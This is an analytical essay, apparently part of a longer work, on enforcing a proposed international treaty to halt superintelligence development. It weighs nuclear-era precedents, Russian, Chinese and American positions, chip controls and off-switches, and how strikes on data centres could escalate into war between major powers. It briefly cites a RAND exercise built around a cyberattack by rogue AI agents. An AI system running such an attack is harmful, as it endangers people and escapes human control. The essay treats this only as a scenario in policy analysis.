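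Dean Acheson, whose committee had produced the proposal that Baruch revised, opposed the punishment clause. He thought it added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly rule out Soviet agreement. His committee had relied on early warning. It wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own. Critics of Article XII similarly argue that a treaty without a written threat would be easier to sign and no harder to enforce.

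The clause may not have decided the outcome. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb the previous August, and he would probably have refused a milder plan too. But he also had an ordinary reason to refuse, because the plan would have removed his veto in a body where countries friendly to the United States had most of the votes. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over inspections and rulings but gives Russia none, so Russia would be in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union under Baruch's plan. The Executive Council could offer Russia a seat, but then Russia could block inspections as well.

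### Programmes that the superpowers left alone

While it had the only atomic bombs, the United States could have attacked the Soviet programme. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote early in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the bomb programme of any country that was not a firm ally. The government never adopted the idea. It had few bombs at first and knew little about where the Soviet plants were. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for one. American planners also expected the Soviet army to respond to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. In 1950 the strategy paper NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack, partly because it would probably not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

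China's nuclear programme is closer to Yudkowsky's example, because both superpowers had reason to want it stopped. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb the next month. In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made its disapproval known, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

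Each superpower raised the idea of attacking China's nuclear program when the other would not go along. By 1969 Washington was beginning to see China as a useful counterweight to Moscow. Today Beijing could value Russia as a counterweight to Washington and refuse to threaten it on America's behalf. Supporters of a halt can answer that nobody expected a Chinese bomb to kill everyone, and that the State Department would have judged the risks differently if it had expected that. That is probably true, but Washington and Beijing would both have to believe strongly, at the same time, that AI would kill everyone.

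India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, a distinction India called discriminatory. All three countries built bombs, and no coalition attacked them for it. Whether the United States penalised them depended on its other interests. It sent aid to Pakistan for most of the 1980s, when it needed Pakistani help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and cut most of that aid in 1990, after the troops had left. It imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan when they tested bombs in 1998, then lifted most of them in 2001, when it again wanted help in Afghanistan. If India built a data centre forbidden by an AI halt during a crisis with China, an American president would be tempted to ignore it.

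The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other, which Yudkowsky finds encouraging. But they cooperated mainly to stop other countries from getting weapons that they each kept by the thousands. Under a halt, the two leading powers would have to give up superintelligence themselves.

### Russia outside the halt

Russian officials have shown little enthusiasm for slowing AI down. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for foreign investment, replied that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, as Karymova (2026) reported in *Глава РФПИ высказался о возможности замедлить развитие ИИ*. Putin has been less clear. On 1 October he said the world needed to work out timely rules for using AI, according to RT's *Путин* (2026), but according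 to a Spanish-language RT headline (2026) from the same day, he warned about attempts to hold AI back.

Putin told a conference on 26 November that Russia must not end up in a situation where somebody abroad presses a button and everything stops working (Kommersant, *Путин*, 2026). He wanted the state to support Russian models and work with companies to build data centres quickly. He was not responding to a proposed treaty, since no government has proposed one, but his remarks suggest that Russia would be hard to recruit.

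Russia has far less computing power than either superpower. In 2021 Yandex introduced Chervonenkis, then the country's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer. Its roughly 1,600 older Nvidia chips are about as powerful as 500 H100s. They could exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations in two months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them about 16 years. Russia has probably bought more chips since. With 10,000 H100s, it could finish the larger run in under ten months.

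Russia would not have to start from nothing, because anyone can download "open-weight" models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December. An embargo can't remove copies that Russians have already downloaded. With 500 H100s, Russia could pass MIRI's 10²³ cap on further training of such a model in six days.

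But Russia would need many more chips to go much beyond the downloaded model, and it cannot make advanced ones itself. Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls on chips and chip-making machines for countries outside the agreement. These could work fairly well against Russia if China enforced them too. If China kept selling, an American embargo would mostly lead Russia to buy from China instead. China could therefore do more to limit a Russian project by enforcing the controls than the coalition could by threatening to bomb a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

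### The United States or China outside the halt

If the United States stopped and China carried on, China would probably need only months to reach today's frontier. Raschka measures each open model's lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as China's Kimi. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag of the leading open-weight models at four months since January 2026. Both comparisons cover only released models, and laboratories may have better private ones. They also don't measure how fast Chinese developers would advance without more advanced American models to learn from.

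A shortage of chips already constrains those developers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But a government determined to build superintelligence could divert chips from customers to training. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China again in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China has its own chip industry, so an embargo would probably slow a Chinese project without stopping it.

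If China stopped and the United States carried on, chip controls would do even less. American companies already own most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, could in principle cut off new ones, but both rely on American military protection.

In public, China has sounded more open to AI limits than the United States. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that when Xi visited the White House in September, he called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" when asked about regulating advanced AI, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). A country that is behind in AI has an interest in limiting the country ahead, so Xi's words are weak evidence that he would accept a halt.

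China's foreign ministry has also criticised talk of a slowdown. After the head of Anthropic called for one and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The next day he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said that China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). That support is hard to reconcile with Article XII, which lets any member attack on its own judgment.

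The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance reports that they discussed superintelligence but not what the word means. A training cap would need a much more precise agreement.

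### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must either move its AI clusters and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, members may still attack it if they have credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence.

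These terms go further than those of earlier treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea claimed in January 2003 that one day was enough, because it had given notice ten years earlier and suspended its withdrawal. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions even though North Korea had left the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against former members, though they admit that the sanctions did not stop North Korea.

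If the United States or China decided to leave the agreement to build superintelligence, it would more likely keep its chips running than surrender them first. With 100,000 chips, it could perform more than 10²⁷ operations during the year of notice. The rule requiring departing members to surrender their chips would still provide a useful warning, because a country that gave notice but kept its chips would have revealed its plans. But the rule also gives countries with many chips a reason never to sign. An outsider faces export controls and the same threat of attack as a former member, but it keeps its chips.

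Scher and colleagues also describe barriers to leaving that would not require an attack. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left. Miles Brundage, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, would make access to the newest chips depend on passing safety audits, with remote off-switches for countries that break the rules or leave.

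Off-switches in AI chips would be most valuable between the United States and China, where a threat of bombing is hardest to believe. Either government could stop the other's training runs without firing a missile. But either could also use the switch in a dispute over Taiwan, and Putin says Russia must never be subject to that kind of button. The chips that countries already own lack secure switches. The two governments would have to add them while both still wanted the halt, because a government that was thinking about leaving would not let the other install one.

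## How a strike on a data centre could lead to war between major powers

Until chips have off-switches, a coalition that wants to stop a major power's training run can use only sabotage or missiles. Whether the loss of one data centre leads to war depends on what governments, their allies and their air-defence crews do over the next few days. The same is true if the data centre is in a small country but a major power owns it, has promised to defend the host country, or has soldiers nearby.

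### What would lead a government to strike

Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark (2025) in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, identify four things that push a state towards preventive attack. They are the size and speed of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and how sure leaders are that the rival will fight or bully them later anyway.

A halt would improve the first of these, because nobody could leap ahead while it held. It would worsen the second, since declared data centres are easy to find. It might also reduce the harm an attacker expects to suffer, if the attacker counted on other members not to retaliate. It would do little about the fourth, which for the United States and China depends heavily on Taiwan.

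Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest when leaders expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive and lasting military advantage. Leaders would also have to believe that they could attack without starting a general war. The leaders who order a strike will therefore tend to be those most confident that it will stay limited, and they may be wrong. In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely.

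Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues take a similar view in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which RAND summarises. They say AI could tempt a newly powerful state into aggression, provoke a preventive war, or make fighting cheaper. It could also cause unrest that leaders try to deflect by attacking another country. AI weapons could start a crisis by accident, and AI advisers could give leaders false or hawkish advice. The researchers expect the usual restraints to hold: leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and people oversee AI systems.

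This is less reassuring about an enforcement strike than about AI in general, because some of those restraints have already failed once a government chooses to attack. But the fear of nuclear war and the habit of managing crises would remain.

### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

Iran's March 2026 drone attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. They began early on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Amazon said the drone in Bahrain struck near the building. The attacks damaged structures and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region, as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*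 (2026).

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify what such data centres do for the enemy's military and intelligence services. The American armed forces run some of their work on AWS, including their use of Anthropic's Claude, but nobody has said publicly whether the drones interrupted that work.

Iran then threatened data centres to deter attacks on itself. Its Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and said it would attack one of their facilities for every assassination in Iran, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* reported that in early April the Guard threatened to attack that data centre if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The ceasefire of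 8 April came too soon afterwards to tell whether the threat had any effect.

Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) warned the day after the ceasefire that such targets remained active. In July the Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). That claim may be exaggerated. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the March strikes and a further disruption in April but no July attack.

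On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by then at the huge complex planned for Abu Dhabi, though its reasons are unknown.

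The strikes show that drones can disable a data centre for more than six months, sometimes without a direct hit. They show much less about escalation, because the United States was already bombing Iran and nobody can tell how it would have responded to the loss of the data centres alone.

### Hitting back in kind

Iran launched its drones in retaliation. A government that had just lost a data centre could also retaliate, and the enforcer's data centres and chip plants would be obvious targets. If the exchange ended there, it would be expensive but limited.

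A strike on a data centre would lead to war only if three things happened in turn. The target would have to retaliate, the retaliation would have to kill many people or hit something more important than a data centre, and the original attacker would have to respond by striking military forces. If the chances of these steps were, hypothetically, 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the previous step had happened, a strike would lead to war 6% of the time.

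Geography makes the second step more likely. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, within an hour's drive of Washington, and missiles flying towards it would look much like an attack on the capital. A strike on a chip plant could release the toxic gases stored there, and TSMC's American plant is in Phoenix. A government that wanted to keep its reply small could choose a remote site and aim at the cooling units outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, points out that destroying some of these units can take a data centre fully offline.

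The attacker can also stop the escalation by accepting one strike in return without responding. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran, after warning Iraq, fired missiles at an Iraqi base that housed American troops. More than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries but none died, and President Trump did not retaliate. The same night, Iranian air-defence crews who were expecting an American attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. This happened even though both governments had kept the exchange limited. If the airliner had been American, Trump might have found restraint much harder.

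### Getting past the air defences

A few missiles might reach a data centre in a small country without trouble. In a large, well-defended country, aircraft would have to get past radars, fighters and missile batteries, which air forces usually try to destroy first. The attackers might want only to reach one building, but the defenders would lose radars without knowing how many aircraft were coming or where they would stop.

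Political leaders can order their pilots not to attack the other country's air defences, but the order may not last. On 7 May 2025 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it said belonged to militants, and lost aircraft. India's defence attaché in Indonesia later blamed the losses on a political decision not to attack Pakistan's military or its air defences. India began hitting air-defence radars on 8 May. By 10 May it was bombing air bases, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day.

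Nuclear forces would complicate an attack on China even more. China's DF-26 missiles can reach the American air base on Guam, so an American commander might want to destroy their launchers before sending bombers from there. But the DF-26 can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a state in that position could feel an "imperative to strike first".

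Leaders don't always draw that conclusion. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar near Armavir that detects incoming nuclear missiles, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has none, so Russia had no reason to expect a nuclear attack to follow. An American missile strike on the same radar would have been much more alarming.

An attacker could avoid much of this by using a few stealthy cruise missiles or by sabotaging the site's power supply from inside the country. It could also forbid its forces to attack nuclear-capable launchers and accept that it might lose some aircraft. The attacker should know before the raid starts whether it can succeed within those limits.

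### When the army uses the same computers

A data centre large enough for a forbidden training run may also serve the armed forces. Kahn notes that the Pentagon's shared cloud and its command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure that banks and taxi apps use. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told him to expect more attacks on data centres if they become hubs for military information.

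Suppose the attacker doesn't know that the data centre also processes satellite pictures for the army. The pictures stop just as the first explosions are reported, and generals suspect that an enemy is blinding them before a larger attack. They put their forces on alert, the attacker's satellites detect this, and each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations for war. A backup at another site could prevent this escalation by restoring the pictures within minutes. An early message from the attacker explaining the target and saying that no more missiles were coming could also prevent it, if the generals believed the message.

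A strike would be most dangerous if the data centre also handled warnings of nuclear attack or orders to nuclear forces. Governments have strong reasons to keep this work off commercial clouds, and there is no public evidence that any of them runs its nuclear forces from one. But military secrecy would make it hard for an attacker to be sure that a particular data centre had no such role.

AI could leave less time to correct a mistake. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems can speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The same systems could help officers tell real signals from false ones, so the effect depends partly on whether anyone has time to check the results.

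### Blaming the wrong country

Sabotage avoids the air defences, but as Mueller notes, the victim may not know who did it. If a Chinese data centre burned down, Beijing would suspect the United States first, although Russia might also want to slow China down and the fire could have been an accident.

The obvious suspect in a cyberattack is sometimes innocent. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over weapons inspections, hackers broke into Pentagon computers and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli. Some attackers also plant false evidence. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics left clues that pointed to North Korea.

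RAND tested how much this uncertainty matters in four runs of an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players acted as the American president's senior security advisers after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. They wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, and many thought the United States currently lacked the means to respond to such an attack.

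Four runs of one scenario are too few to estimate the odds of a mistake. The players also advised only one government, so the exercise does not show how a wrongly accused country would have reacted. It does show how much the response depends on the first guess about what caused the incident. Advisers would want China's help with containment if they suspected an escaped AI system, but might want to punish China if they suspected it was responsible.

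For sabotage to cause a war this way, the victim has to act before its investigators finish. It usually has little need to, because a ruined training run wastes money and time but does not force a decision within minutes, as an incoming missile does. The pressure to act quickly would come from fear of a second attack or from a public that had already decided who was guilty.

The enforcers can also make mistakes. In spring 2026 the American military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who told CNN that the incident "almost started a war". The source may have overstated the danger, but a coalition searching thousands of buildings for hidden chips would probably also rely on AI to analyse its evidence.

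### Allies on both sides

An alliance can turn a dispute between two countries into a larger war, although most defence treaties let governments decide how to respond. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary". NATO members could therefore answer a strike on a data centre in Germany with sanctions.

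Governments have also shown that they can wait for the facts. In November 2022 a missile killed two people on a Polish farm, and early reports blamed Russia. Poland and its NATO allies spent the next day examining the evidence and concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian missile fired at incoming Russian ones. If Poland had demanded immediate retaliation, its allies would have had to choose between abandoning a member and attacking the wrong country.

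Yudkowsky's example is a data centre in North Korea. A 1961 treaty commits China to give North Korea military help if it is attacked, so China would be attacking its own ally if it joined the strike. Beijing could argue that North Korea had provoked the attack, but Russia, which has its own defence treaty with North Korea, might not agree.

Allies can also become involved by letting the attacker use bases on their territory. Markovic writes that Gulf states hosting American bases became targets in 2026. If American aircraft took off from Japan or South Korea to bomb a data centre, the country they bombed would have a military reason to fire at those bases, and the United States has promised to defend Japan and South Korea. The United States could avoid this risk by flying from its own territory or firing from submarines. Otherwise it would need the host's consent in advance, and the host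 could refuse.

### A crisis over Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might defend. Without a halt, a country losing the AI race could attack the factories to slow everyone else down. A halt would weaken that motive, but it would create a new problem in Taiwan.

The chip factory monitoring in MIRI's draft agreement would have to cover Taiwan. Beijing does not accept that Taiwan is a state, so it might object if Taiwan signed. Taiwan would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into its most valuable factories.

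Suppose the monitors lose track of 20,000 chips that left a Taiwanese plant. China says a forbidden project is receiving them, and its coast guard begins stopping ships to search for more. The United States has spent years preparing for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and the searches look like the start of one. It sends warships to escort merchant vessels, and two ships collide or somebody opens fire. Both countries now have large forces close together, and neither wants to withdraw first.

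The escalation could stop at each stage. Inspectors from a neutral country could trace the chips, and officials could search the cargo at the port where it arrived. Washington could wait a few days to see whether China let ships through after inspecting them, and commanders could keep their warships apart. But Article XII would give China a new argument for the search. The drafters could remove that argument by barring members from using force in or around Taiwan without the consent of both the United States and China.

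### What players do in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Typically, four teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The players decide how to spend money, computing power and talent as AI becomes more capable.

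In the game's AI races, players often split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. When players used force earlier in the game, it was mostly over Taiwan. Losing the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Players sometimes agreed to slow down, but they found it hard to establish trust and commonly deceived each other. Over the years, the organisers became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing that governments with opposing ideologies can keep running their own countries.

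These findings come from an outside specialist's interviews with the three lead facilitators about what they remembered, not from a count of how many games ended in war. The sessions averaged under five hours, and the game's designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Players faced no real consequences, so they may have been more willing to bomb than they would be in office. The results are better evidence of which disputes come up than of how often those disputes would lead to war. The games also simulated a race, so the results apply most directly to what would happen if a halt collapsed.

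### How often limited strikes stay limited

Many governments have bombed another country once or twice and then stopped. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base that Russian troops also used. It warned Russia first, and Russia protested but did not retaliate. In January 2024 Iran attacked what it called a militant base in Pakistan. Pakistan hit what it called militant hideouts in Iran two days later, and the ambassadors were returning to their posts before the end of the month. Iran and Pakistan could each claim that they had not attacked the other state. An enforcer might benefit from a similar distinction if it described its target as a dangerous machine and left the army and the government alone.

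Other limited strikes were followed by larger wars. In August 1964 President Johnson ordered a single day of bombing against North Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American ships, the second of which probably never happened. Within eight months the United States was bombing the country regularly and had landed combat troops. The bombing of Iran in June 2025 ended after 12 days, and a larger war followed eight months later. After a month, both cases would have looked like successes.

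Attacks between nuclear powers are far rarer. India and Pakistan bombed each other in 2019 and 2025, and neither exchange became a general war. But with only two cases, the true risk that such an exchange leads to general war could still be as high as 78%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Adding the Soviet-Chinese border fighting of 1969, the Kargil conflict of 1999 and the deadly brawl between Indian and Chinese soldiers in 2020 brings the total to five cases and lowers the limit only to 45%. It would take 59 such clashes in a row without a general war to show with the same confidence that the risk is below 5%.

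Even that calculation assumes that the cases are alike and that leaders attack at random. But leaders tend to attack when they expect the other side to show restraint, so the record leaves out the crises in which someone judged an attack too dangerous. None of the five cases involved a project that one side considered a threat to human survival. That belief could make an enforcer more willing to continue after a first strike failed. It might also make the target easier to calm, if its leaders could be persuaded that the enforcer wanted only to stop the project.

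### Lowering the risk

An enforcer that attacked one nuclear power's data centre would need to tell the other nuclear powers about the attack before their radars detected it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. But notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to order a nuclear launch. Norway had told Russia about the rocket weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews.

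Warning the target itself is harder, because the owner could use the time to copy the model and prepare air defences. But a warning of an hour or two would save many of the staff, whose deaths would make retaliation more likely, and would leave the owner little time to remove the chips.

Governments also need a hotline that both sides will answer in a crisis. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three journalists, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for nearly a week. China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. Nobody retaliated in any of these cases, but governments might have less time to talk after a strike on a data centre. The United States and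 China could practise such calls on the channel they agreed on in September 2026, with officials authorised to say whether more missiles are coming.

Governments could agree to share technical evidence of possible sabotage with neutral investigators and to wait a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, before responding to an unexplained loss. This would give an innocent state a chance to clear itself, although a guilty one would lose little by agreeing.

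In the invented example of retaliation, measures that cut each of the three chances by a third would reduce the risk of war from 6% to under 2%. Real measures would not reduce each chance equally, and some would conflict with the halt. For example, Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend dispersing and hardening data centres, but enforcers want the opposite.

Keeping military computing separate conflicts much less with the halt. Governments could move military work out of every data centre with enough chips to break the training cap, and declare that they had done so. An enforcer would then be less likely to hit an army's computers by accident, and the target country would have less reason to mistake the strike for the start of an invasion. A government might cheat by leaving some military work in a large data centre as a shield, so the agreement could require any site that hosts military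 work to stay below the size needed for a dangerous training run.
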